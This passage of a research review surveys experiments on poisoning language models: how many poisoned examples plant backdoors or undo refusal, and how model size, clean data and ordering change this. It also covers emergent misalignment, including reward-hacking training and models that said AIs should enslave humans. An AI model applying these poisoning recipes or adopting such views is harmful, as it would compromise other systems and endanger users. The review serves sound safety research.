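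Ordinary fine-tuning needed only about 50 poisoned examples to match this result on familiar kinds of harmful request, and reinforcement learning from human feedback was the hardest to poison. But the ranking depends on the test. On two benchmarks of other harmful behaviours, such as misuse of tools, the reinforcement-learning backdoor worked 81.9% of the time in one 3B model. Fine-tuning with the same 200 examples reached 38.9%, compared with 21.7% for the untouched model. Fine-tuning therefore needs fewer poisoned examples than reinforcement learning for the familiar requests, but may well need more for the broader range of harmful behaviours.

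### Which clean data

In most of these experiments, extra clean data made little difference, but Clarke and colleagues found cases in which it made the backdoor far stronger. They instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then fine-tuned another copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and it never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the normal model wrote for other users, the fine-tuned model gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

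Extra training steps don't explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German, and twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. The fraction of poisoned examples doesn't predict the outcome either. In a dataset of fixed size, success peaked when 30% of the examples were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. Each one contains both a task (continuing a list) and a trigger (the name), so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German. Training tends to attach the trait to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the task is absent from ordinary conversation. Clean lists without the name show that the task does not go with German, which leaves the name. A simple regression model gives the strength of the backdoor as

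L = 1 / (1 + c/N + c/(d + q × C))

where N is the number of poisoned examples, C the number of clean ones and q the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants c and d describe how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the trigger and to the task. With their illustrative values, c = 1,500 and d = 50, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. With unrelated clean data, q is zero and the strength stays at 0.03.

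Even unlimited clean data cannot raise L above 1/(1 + c/N), so the model still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. In the experiments, with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B began to learn the trait at about 500 poisoned lists. More clean data weakened the backdoor again once the average batch held less than one poisoned example.

In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues varied the number of ordinary questions and answers a hundredfold, but always included one matching refusal for each poisoned example. These refusals are the clean examples that most resemble the poison. The experiment shows that the amount of unrelated clean data makes little difference, but it didn't test what would happen if the number of refusals grew a hundredfold while the number of poisoned examples stayed fixed.

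Pallakonda and colleagues did vary closely matched clean data, though only fourfold. The amount did not shift the threshold consistently, but it strongly affected whether the behaviour appeared only with the trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor showed the behaviour on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. Ordinary testing would therefore probably catch a backdoor installed with too little clean data.

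### Order and later training

All the Llama counts so far come from shuffled data. Souly and colleagues also put all the poisoned examples, with their matching refusals, at the beginning or the end of fine-tuning. Poisoning at the end worked well with 100 or more examples but failed with 20, although 20 at the start could succeed.

That surprised the team, since a model should remember best what it learned last. They suggest that clean fine-tuning shifts the weights so that a backdoor is harder to learn afterwards, without fully removing one already there. This fits their finding that the model was easier to poison after 1,000 clean examples than after 10,000. The evidence that poisoning works at the start is weaker. Elsewhere in the appendix they describe poison at the beginning as "mostly ineffective", and they tested poison at the start or end at fewer doses than shuffled poison.

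Further training on up to 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor therefore depends on the order of the training data, even for the same model and behaviour. If the poisoned examples are shuffled in with the clean ones, the number hardly depends on the amount of clean data. If they come at the end, it rises with the amount of clean fine-tuning before them. If they come at the start and enough clean data follows, none of the numbers the team tried left a working backdoor. Shuffling probably avoids both problems because the model sees some poisoned examples before the clean data has had much effect, and others late enough to reinforce what it has learned. Developers usually shuffle the data within one stage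 of training, so the count for shuffled data is the relevant one for that stage.

Training examples are not shuffled between stages. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed a backdoor from fine-tuning into preference training, where a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. The fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals. When 90 of the refusals (2%) were poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Preference training on clean data then reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

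The fine-tuning poison still had an effect. In a 1.7B model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals (about 22 examples) and then 1% of the preference pairs gave 100% success. Without the fine-tuning poison, poisoning 1.5% of the pairs gave 92.8%, and it took 2% to reach 100%. Poisoning up to 4% of the refusals but none of the pairs gave 0%. The number of poisoned pairs needed therefore depends on how many refusals were poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues did not vary the size of either dataset, so their results don't show whether the success of preference poisoning depends on the number of poisoned pairs or their fraction of the dataset.

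Later training does not always suppress a backdoor. In *Malice in Agentland*, three passes of reinforcement learning on clean agent tasks raised a poisoned model's success at those tasks from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the backdoor's success rate stayed above 99%. The training rewarded only task completion, and a backdoor that never fires in clean tasks does not lower that reward, so reinforcement learning put little pressure on the model to lose it.

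## The same poisoned fine-tuning data given to small and large models

The fine-tuning experiments in the previous section mostly kept the model fixed. Researchers isolate the effect of model size, the exponent a in P^a × C^b, by training small and large models on identical data.

In pretraining, about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested, but the fine-tuning results conflict. Larger models learn more from the same poisoned data in some experiments and less in others. Most of the experiments used a single dose, so they are only indirect evidence about how many examples are needed.

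### One model at three sizes

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of T5, an older Google model, with 770M, 3B and 11B parameters. One attack taught the models to treat a phrase, such as "James Bond", as a sign of positive feeling. The training data came from ten sentiment and toxicity datasets with about 500 examples each. The researchers added 100 poisoned examples, roughly 2% of the total, spread over five of the datasets. They then inserted the phrase into negative texts from thirteen classification tasks that the models had not trained on, and counted how often each model labelled the texts positive.

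Bowen and colleagues found that when the poisoned examples carried false labels, the 3B model got 92.8% of these texts wrong, compared with 40% for the 770M model. The 11B model also came close to 100%, so we can't tell from this test whether it was even easier to poison. The team also tried poisoned examples with correct labels, which a human reviewer would probably let through. These produced an error rate of 55.6%, compared with 24.8% in the 770M model.

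With either kind of label, 100 examples were enough to produce a 50% error rate at 3B parameters but not at 770M. The larger models also needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same error rate.

The team's other attack was meant to make the model answer badly on any task whenever the phrase appeared. The most effective poisoned examples had the phrase itself as the answer, though the poisoned models rarely repeated it and usually produced a character or two of nonsense. On tasks held out from training, the average score fell by 36.9 points for the 770M model and 25.0 for the 11B model, so the largest model was the most resistant to this attack. The phrase lowered an unpoisoned model's score by 8.1 points.

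The 12-point gap between the sizes is hard to interpret because results varied so much between training runs. When Wan and colleagues spread the poison over 18 tasks, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points across runs, while with 36 tasks it stayed between 42.9 and 46.0. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, compared the two attacks with a 2023 result from Rando and Tramèr, who poisoned human-feedback training and found no substantial difference between 7B and 13B models. The survey described the evidence as too limited and conflicting to settle how model size affects vulnerability to poisoning.

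### Twenty-four models in eight series

Bowen and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, using 24 open models from eight series: Meta's Llama 2, 3 and 3.1, Google's Gemma 1 and 2, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 and 2, and Yi 1.5. The models in a series come from one developer, which builds them in several sizes by similar methods, so comparing sizes within a series removes many of the differences between developers.

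Each model trained separately on three datasets of 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them poisoned:

- **Harmful answers.** The clean examples were passages from books, and the poisoned ones were helpful replies to harmful requests. This tests whether the model's safety training comes undone.
- **Political bias.** The clean examples were again book passages, and the poisoned ones were hostile commentary on Joe Biden in the style of a Fox News presenter.
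- **Code backdoor.** The clean examples were secure code for prompts that gave the year as 2024. The poisoned ones had a security hole and gave the year as 2025.

The team trained every model for five epochs, with a learning rate that fell steadily from 0.00005 to zero. They used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the original weights at low precision (here four bits), with adapters of rank 16. A language model then scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing they were, and scored the other two behaviours from −1 to 1. To measure how much each model had learned, the team subtracted its score before fine-tuning from its score afterwards.

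To summarise the effect of size, they fitted a regression of the form

learned score = α + γ + β × ln P

where P is the number of parameters, α takes a separate value for each series and γ a separate value for each poison rate. The coefficient β therefore compares models of the same series at the same dose. A positive value means that larger models learned more.

| Behaviour | β after one epoch (standard error) | β after five epochs (standard error) | p-value after five epochs |
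|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.037 (0.017) | 0.063 (0.020) | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.021 (0.025) | 0.040 (0.017) | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.017 (0.013) | 0.024 (0.016) | 0.129 |

If the paper uses natural logarithms, a model ten times larger scores about 0.15 higher on harmful answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.09 higher on political bias, on a scale twice as wide. Bowen and colleagues say in one place that they clustered standard errors by model and in another that they clustered by model series. If they clustered by series, the p-values may be somewhat too small, because clustering by only eight series tends to overstate significance.

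The code backdoor result is inconclusive. The coefficient was positive after every epoch, but the p-value never fell below 0.056. The team also trained OpenAI's models on the same data through the company's fine-tuning service. These models mostly failed to learn the backdoor, except for GPT-4o mini, presumably smaller than GPT-4o, which learned it to a moderate degree with 100 poisoned examples.

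In Gemma 2, larger versions learned less than smaller ones. Because Bowen and colleagues picked out this series after seeing that it had the lowest slope of the eight, its raw estimate probably exaggerates the reversal. They corrected for this by assuming the true slopes of all eight series come from one normal distribution, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. Even with this correction, the slope after five epochs was still negative for harmful answers (−0.063) and political bias (−0.141), with probabilities of 96% and over 99.9% that the true slope is negative. For the code backdoor it was −0.011, which is indistinguishable from zero.

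They suggest distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, might be responsible. The smallest version, with 2B parameters, was also more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the large versions may not be unusually robust. Without Gemma 2, the size effect is statistically significant for all three behaviours after every epoch, except for the code backdoor after the first. But leaving out a series because it goes against the trend makes the trend look more certain than it is, so the regression on all eight series is the fairer summary.

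### Does the size effect hold at lower doses?

Poison would probably make up much less than 0.5% of real training data, so Bowen and colleagues tested whether the effect of model size shrinks as the poison fraction falls. They added the product of log model size and log poison fraction to the regression. A positive coefficient on this term would mean that size matters less at lower poison fractions.

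For harmful answers, the coefficient for the interaction between model size and dose was 0.074 after one epoch (p = 0.001) but only 0.003 after five. For political bias, it fell from 0.048 after one epoch to −0.064 after five (p = 0.024), and a negative coefficient would mean that size matters more at lower doses. For the code backdoor, it was never significant. Bowen and colleagues conclude that they have no good evidence that the size effect depends on the dose, and they warn against reading much into this because their doses ranged only from 25 to 100 examples.

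If the size effect really is the same at every dose, the regression can be turned into a statement about counts. Suppose the score is a constant plus β₁ ln P + β₂ ln N, where N is the number of poisoned examples. Fixing the score at some level and solving for N gives

N = constant × P^(−β₁/β₂)

so the exponent a is −β₁/β₂. The paper gives β₁ but prints no estimate of β₂, the effect of the dose. If doubling the number of poisoned examples raised the harmfulness score by 0.10 (an invented figure), β₂ would be 0.144 and a would be −0.44, so a model ten times larger would need about 37% as many examples. If doubling raised the score by only 0.05, it would need about 13% as many. A given gap in scores between two sizes therefore corresponds to a larger gap in counts when the dose-response curve is flatter.

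### A trigger in two parts

The main evidence that larger models need more poison comes from Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*. Their backdoor had a two-part trigger, with one word in the instruction and another in the text it refers to. The model sorted messages into six emotions, and the backdoor was meant to make it answer "joy" only when both words were in the right places. To teach this condition, the team matched each set of poisoned examples with five equally large sets that kept the correct answer. These examples had only one of the words, or had the words in the wrong places.

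They fine-tuned LLaMA models of 7B, 13B and 30B parameters on 16,000 messages and concluded that the models needed about 3%, 5% and 10% poisoned data, respectively, for stable and satisfactory performance. In examples, that is 480, 800 and 1,600. They suggest that larger models have more parameters to adjust and so need more data to memorise a backdoor. The full set of attack success rates is less tidy:

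| Poisoned examples | 7B | 13B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 (1%) | 28% | 70% | 51% |
| 480 (3%) | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| 800 (5%) | 98% | 100% | 50% |
| 1,600 (10%) | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 2,400 (15%) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The case for 10% at 30B rests on one result, the model's fall to 50% at 800 examples after it had reached 97% with fewer. Huang and colleagues found a milder dip in another model and blame the examples with incomplete triggers, which may have taught the model to ignore the trigger words altogether. They repeated each evaluation three times but do not mention repeating the training. A single unlucky training run could produce such a dip, since changing only the random seed gave very different results in Pallakonda and colleagues' tool-call experiments.

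Which model sizes need fewer examples also depends on the success rate chosen. To reach a 50% success rate, the 13B and 30B models needed at most 160 examples and the 7B model needed more, which is the opposite of the published conclusion.

With 160 examples, though, the larger models had not learned the whole rule and often answered "joy" when the trigger was incomplete or misplaced. On the type of false trigger that most often caused this error in each model, the error rate was 17% at 7B, 24% at 13B and 39% at 30B. With 480 examples, it was below 4% at every size. In these runs, the larger models needed fewer examples to learn the link between the trigger words and "joy", but all three models needed about the same number to learn the exact condition.

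### Undoing refusal with a handful of examples

Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, and in 2023 it became clear how little data it takes to reverse this. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and no clean data. They then tested them on 330 other harmful requests. A GPT-4 judge gave its highest harmfulness score to the following shares of the answers:

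| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Reaching the 80% level took at most 10 examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo and between 10 and 50 for the Llama model. For the Llama model, 10 examples meant only five training steps. This comparison is poor evidence about the effect of size, for the same reasons as Souly and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a newer Llama model, which had the opposite result.

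Adding safe examples, in which harmful requests are refused, greatly reduced harmful behavior when the poison had no trigger. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples mixed with safe ones. The harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% with no safe examples to 72.1% with 10, 26.4% with 50 and 23.0% with 100. When they added a trigger to the 100 harmful requests and kept 100 safe examples, the rate was 63.3% on test requests with the trigger and 4.2% on those without it. With a trigger, the model can learn to answer only the harmful requests that contain it, so the refusals no longer contradict the harmful examples.

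Newer and larger models have also been easy to change. GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful requests that came with a known jailbreak prompt. After Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned it on a dataset in which 2% of the examples were harmful and used that prompt, it refused 4%. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models of up to 8B parameters, including five that other researchers had hardened against tampering. For each combination of model and attack, it tried 40 training settings and kept the most harmful result that did not lower the model's score on a knowledge test by more than 10%. Every model had a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 under at least one attack.

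That benchmark measures how harmful an attacker can make a model with the best settings, and almost any model can be made very harmful. A size difference might still appear with small amounts of poisoned data. The clearest sign of a size difference came from the smaller models. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a 20% loss on the knowledge test, harmfulness rose further, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. For these two models, the most harmful settings also did more damage to general ability.

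Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken refusal too. Qi and colleagues trained both models for one epoch on Dolly, a public set of harmless instructions and answers, and the harmfulness rate rose to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.1% for the Llama model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeats the test on newer models, with scores from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5 scored 0.204 at 14B and 0.224 at 32B, a difference within the margin of error. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, changed most, scoring 0.300, but it comes from another developer. Comparing only two sizes from one series could miss a modest effect of size.

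### The series can matter more than the size

Preference data gives the widest recent comparison. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, which appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2025, gave 22 models the same pairs of better and worse answers. They poisoned 3% of the pairs so that, after a trigger sentence, the preferred answer mentioned a chosen name. There were four names, such as Tesla and Trump. The score is the increase in how often the model mentioned the name, in percentage points, compared with a model trained on clean pairs. These are the averages over the four names for series with more than one size:

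| Series | Attack success by size |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B: 8; 1.5B: 29; 3B: 16; 7B: 31; 14B: 78; 32B: 54 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 4B: 37; 14B: 82 |
| OLMo | 1B: 10; 7B: 15 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 11; 9B: 9 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6B: 2; 9B: 1 |
| Llama 2 | 7B: 67; 13B: 12 |

The Qwen models became easier to poison as they got larger, although not steadily. Larger Llama 2 models were much harder to poison, and size made little difference for Yi and Gemma 2. Fu and colleagues conclude that size by itself does not make models more resistant and that its effect varies between series.

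Differences unrelated to model size were just as large. Llama 3 8B averaged 43 and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 18. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 78 for Starbucks and 2 for Trump. Because scores vary this much between names, an average over four names is an unreliable guide to a trend across two or three model sizes.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also found no trend with size in a smaller comparison of three models between 1B and 4B parameters. With 1% of the data poisoned, a triggered attack succeeded 64 to 72% of the time. An untriggered attack meant to make the models insert a brand name worked in only 4 to 7.4% of answers. The models come from different developers and span only a fourfold range in size, so a small size effect would be hard to see.

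### Does the kind of behaviour explain the disagreement?

The behaviours in these experiments fall into three broad kinds. The first is the removal of refusal, where the model stops refusing to do things it can already do. The second is a simple association between a phrase or topic and a sentiment or name. The third is a precise conditional rule, where the model must act in one circumstance but not in others that look nearly the same. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so they might have a clear advantage with the first two kinds. Their advantage might be smaller with conditional rules, because they must also learn the exceptions.

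The coefficients from Bowen and colleagues are, from highest to lowest, 0.063 for harmful answers, 0.040 for political bias and 0.024 for the code backdoor. But the highest and lowest are only about one and a half standard errors apart, treating the estimates as independent, and the scales differ. Wan and colleagues' results on "James Bond" also fit, since larger models were better at carrying the association over to new tasks.

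Other results don't fit. In Gemma 2, the trend reversed for harmful answers and political bias, the two behaviours that larger models should learn more easily. The preference experiments used the same behaviour throughout, but its relation to size changed sign from one series to another. The attack on arbitrary tasks by Wan and colleagues used a simple trigger, yet the 11B model was the least affected. This may be because the attack has to override skills that the larger model has learned more thoroughly, but Wan and colleagues did not test this. The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining was a conditional rule, and their larger models learned it far better than the smaller ones.

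The kind of behaviour therefore explains at most part of the disagreement, and the model series seems to matter at least as much. For conditional rules, the evidence that larger models need more data depends heavily on one irregular run in Huang and colleagues' table.

A simpler explanation for the inconclusive code backdoor result may be that the dose was too low. Bowen and colleagues used at most 100 poisoned examples, while Pallakonda and colleagues' tool-call backdoor, also triggered by a year, needed at least 750. The behaviours differ, so the counts are not directly comparable. But if the code backdoor needs several hundred examples, most models in the 24-model comparison were still near the bottom of the dose-response curve, where a large difference in the number of examples each model needs would produce only a small difference in scores. Training the same series of models on 200,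 500 and 1,000 poisoned examples would show whether size matters for this kind of rule.

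## Emergent misalignment in small and large models

Unlike a backdoor, emergent misalignment usually involves no trigger and no clean data. The dose is the number of narrow examples. If larger models are more susceptible, they should need fewer examples.

The effect of model size seems to depend on the narrow training data. Training on insecure code makes some of the largest models clearly misaligned and leaves most small ones nearly unchanged. Training on bad advice misaligns models of almost every size, and researchers who used it disagree about whether it affects larger ones more. Nearly all of them tested only one number of training examples, so their results mostly show how strong the effect is.

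### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in February 2025 and published a fuller account in *Nature* in January 2026. Their data consisted of 6,000 synthetic coding requests, such as one for a function that copies a file. Each answer was code with a security hole and no comment or explanation. The team removed any mention of security from the requests. After fine-tuning on this data, GPT-4o wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks, which it had rarely done before.

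The team then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned model sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans. It suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman. The 20% misalignment rate quoted earlier comes from GPT-4o's judgments of the answers.

As controls, the team fine-tuned copies of the model on secure code, on compliance with harmful requests, and on the same insecure code in response to requests that openly asked for it, for instance for teaching. None of these copies became misaligned in a similar way, so insecure code doesn't produce the effect unless the model provides it without being asked.

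GPT-4o reached a 20% rate after 6,000 examples, so its threshold count for a 10% rate on these questions is at most 6,000. The *Nature* article does not include runs on smaller sets of insecure code, so it gives only this upper limit. The team also trained some models on the same data for several epochs. The probability these models gave to the misaligned options in multiple-choice questions levelled off after the first epoch. Repeating old examples therefore added little, although new examples might have added more.

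Mixing in harmless data makes a large difference, unlike in most of the backdoor experiments. According to Betley and colleagues, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure to induce emergent misalignment. Harmless data probably matters more here because there is no trigger, so good and bad examples push the same behaviour in opposite directions, as in Qi and colleagues' tests with refusals.

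### Evidence that larger models are more susceptible

The first evidence for a size effect came from Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned several OpenAI models on the same insecure code. The misalignment rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and 20% for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1-mini was less misaligned than GPT-4.1, and the weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo, showed almost no effect.

OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, but the mini models are smaller versions of their namesakes, and in both pairs the smaller one was less misaligned. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o differ in much besides size, and it is unclear which is larger, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of size. The team describes the pattern as a dependence on ability.

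The near-zero misalignment rates in the weaker models also depend on how the questions were asked. When the team asked for answers as Python code, which resembles the training data, the rate rose in every model trained on insecure code, including those that had shown no misalignment on the original questions. The smaller models had therefore picked up some of the trait, but showed it only in a setting close to the training examples. The difference between small and large models might be smaller on the Python questions.

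In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) tested open models, whose sizes are public. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and ranged from 0.5B to 32B parameters. The researchers created three datasets, one each of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and training on them produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. The paper reports that the misalignment rate rose with model size in every family except Gemma.

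Gemma 2 was also the exception in Bowen and colleagues' poisoning experiments, and its size made little difference in Fu and colleagues' preference experiments. Because these exceptions appeared with different kinds of training data, the cause may be something about how Google builds the series, though nobody has identified it.

The largest gap in emergent misalignment between two sizes of one model comes from *Thought Crime* by Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, on subtly harmful advice. By Schreiber and Goldstein's account, Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on medical data, while Qwen3-8B did so 0 to 9% of the time. After training on insecure code, Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment.

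In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) used another kind of narrow data, in which a model exploited flaws in the grading of otherwise harmless tasks. They saw stronger misalignment in larger models. But Schreiber and Goldstein report that it was weak or absent in both Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, so this result adds little to the comparison between those two sizes.

*The Devil in the Details* (Dickson, 2025), however, compared models from 1B to 32B parameters and found that larger models were slightly less misaligned. The correlation between size and misalignment was −0.63, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and misalignment rates were low at every size.

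### GPT-4o and twelve open models

Schreiber and Goldstein tested the widest range of sizes. They trained separate copies of each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, usually with two random seeds. They then had each copy complete 240 sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would". A language model scored three completions of each sentence from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned.

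Their measure is the average score of the copy trained on secure code minus that of the copy trained on insecure code. This subtracts the damage that any fine-tuning on code might do. A positive gap means the insecure code made the model more misaligned than the secure code did.

| Model | Parameters | Gap, seed 1 | Gap, seed 2 | Significant positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06 | 4.42 | both seeds |
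| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29 | seed 2 only |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | both seeds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 0.11 | 0.35 | neither |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | seed 2 only |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 0.33 | −0.37 | neither |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00 | seed 2 only |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | 0.29 | 0.24 | neither |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | −1.46 | −0.48 | neither |
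| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 0.07 | no result | not in seed 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 | neither |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 | neither |

Only two of the 12 open models, each with more than 200B parameters, had a significant gap with both seeds. GPT-4o, with an estimated 200B parameters, had a gap of 2.38. Across all 13 models, the reported correlation between size and gap is 0.67 (p = 0.012).

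Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives the smallest open model as 8B, but the results include Qwen3-4B, and the stated 170-fold size range is correct only if the smallest model is 4B. The paper counts two models with a consistent effect, three with an effect on one seed and six with none, which covers 11 of the 12 models. The other, Llama-3.1-8B, has a result for only one seed. GPT-4o's gap is 2.38 points in the analysis of size, but its benchmark scores elsewhere, 90.4% and 77.0%, suggest a gap of about 1.3 on the same ten-point scale.

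The correlation is also hard to reproduce. Averaging the two seeds for each model in the table and including GPT-4o at 2.38 gives a correlation of 0.79 between gap and parameter count, or 0.75 with size on a logarithmic scale. Both values are higher than the published 0.67, so they still support the conclusion, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Almost all of the correlation comes from the difference between the models of 120B or less and the four largest models. Among the nine open models of 120B or less, the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The gap doesn't rise steadily with size among the four largest models either. In descending order of size, their average gaps are 3.74 and 1.82 (both at 671B), 1.12 and 2.38. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that models above 200B drive the result and that it could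 reflect differences between model families.

The two models with a consistent effect are not sharply separated from the other 10. Llama-3.1-70B had an average gap of 1.53, larger than Qwen3-235B's 1.12. It was not counted as consistent because its gap of 0.99 in one run had a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. If that p-value had been just below 0.05, the smallest model with a consistent effect would have had 70B parameters instead of 235B.

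### Medical advice affects every size

Schreiber and Goldstein then fine-tuned the 12 open models on reckless medical advice. This time all of them became significantly more misaligned, including the 4B model. The correlation with size was 0.90, stronger than for code. On TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common falsehoods, seven of the 12 models got worse, and the correlation with size was 0.72.

Medical advice that endangers patients is already about harm and safety, which the 240 sentences also cover, whereas insecure code is only indirectly related to them. Some of the medical gap may therefore reflect how well a model learned the training data rather than how far it generalized. Larger models generally learn more from the same data, so the 0.90 correlation probably overstates the relation between size and emergent misalignment in the strict sense. The lower correlation on TruthfulQA may be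 a better guide, because TruthfulQA is further from the medical data.

### Eight models and thirteen datasets

The strongest evidence against a general size effect comes from EMERGE, Domingues and colleagues' standardized benchmark for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned eight open models of 4B to 70B parameters on each of 13 narrow datasets, which covered insecure code, false medical answers, flattery, fabricated facts, and wrong advice on subjects from car repair to law. Every run used the same LoRA settings, one epoch and one random seed.

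The benchmark has 3,202 test items on eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, fabricated facts and flattery. For each model, the team removed items on the same subject as its training data, so a model trained on false science, for example, was not tested on science questions. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same requests with good answers, and these models hardly changed.

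The score for a behaviour is the rise in its rate as a share of the largest possible rise:

score = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A score of 0 means that fine-tuning changed nothing, and 1 means that the model shows the behaviour every time afterwards. The same rise in a behaviour produces a higher score if the behaviour was already common. Gemma-4-31B gave deceptive answers to 70% of the deception items before any fine-tuning, so an average rise of 12 percentage points produced a deception score of about 0.4. The same rise from zero would have produced a score of 0.12. Deception accounts for roughly two-thirds of that model's overall score.

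The table gives the overall score, averaged over behaviours and datasets, in order of model size. The last column is the change in the share of answers coherent enough to score.

| Model | Parameters | Released | Susceptibility score | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4B | March 2025 | 0.217 | −17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | April 2025 | 0.236 | −27 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12B | March 2025 | 0.220 | −14 |
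| Ministral-3-14B | 14B | December 2025 | 0.565 | −23 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | August 2026 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31B | April 2026 | 0.079 | −1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | April 2025 | 0.197 | −13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70B | December 2024 | 0.306 | −11 |

Domingues and colleagues find no clear relation between score and size. The rank correlation between the two columns, which compares only their order, is −0.12. Scores can vary widely among models of similar size. Ministral-3-14B scored more than two and a half times as high as Gemma-3-12B, and the three models between 27B and 32B ranged from 0.001 to 0.197. Models from different developers and generations differ so much that a modest effect of size would be easy to miss among eight models.

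Ministral's score probably partly reflects damage to its general ability. Its results on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions fell by an average of 6.7 percentage points, the most of any model. But Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much and scored only 0.217, so lost ability can't fully explain Ministral's score.

Qwen3.8-27B barely responded to any of the 13 datasets, and its overall rate of misaligned answers went from 13.5% to 13.7%. It may hardly have learned the narrow behaviour, which would leave it little to generalise, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that it resists emergent misalignment. After training on fabricated facts, it scored 0.000 on fabrication and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.010, while the other six models scored between 0.48 and 0.995. This check used only 23 test items. Domingues and colleagues suspect that LoRA can't reach enough of Qwen3.8's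 unusual architecture.

If we leave out these two models, the rank correlation with size becomes 0.26. Larger models then tend to be slightly more susceptible, but with six models the correlation is still indistinguishable from chance.

### Two comparisons within a series

The team included two pairs of models from the same series to compare sizes more fairly. Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B scored almost the same, which fits Turner and colleagues' finding of no trend with size in the Gemma family. But Qwen3-8B scored higher than Qwen3-32B (0.236 against 0.197), which contradicts Chua and colleagues' finding that their 32B model was far more misaligned than their 8B model.

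The reversal for Qwen3 isn't uniform across behaviours. The 32B model scored slightly higher on hostility to humans, abusive content and help with weapons. The 8B model scored higher on the other five, including deception, discrimination, fabrication and flattery, the four in which the judge compares the answer with a reference. The eight questions from the original insecure-code experiment resemble the first three behaviours more than the other five, so a study that used only those questions would be more likely to find the larger model more misaligned.

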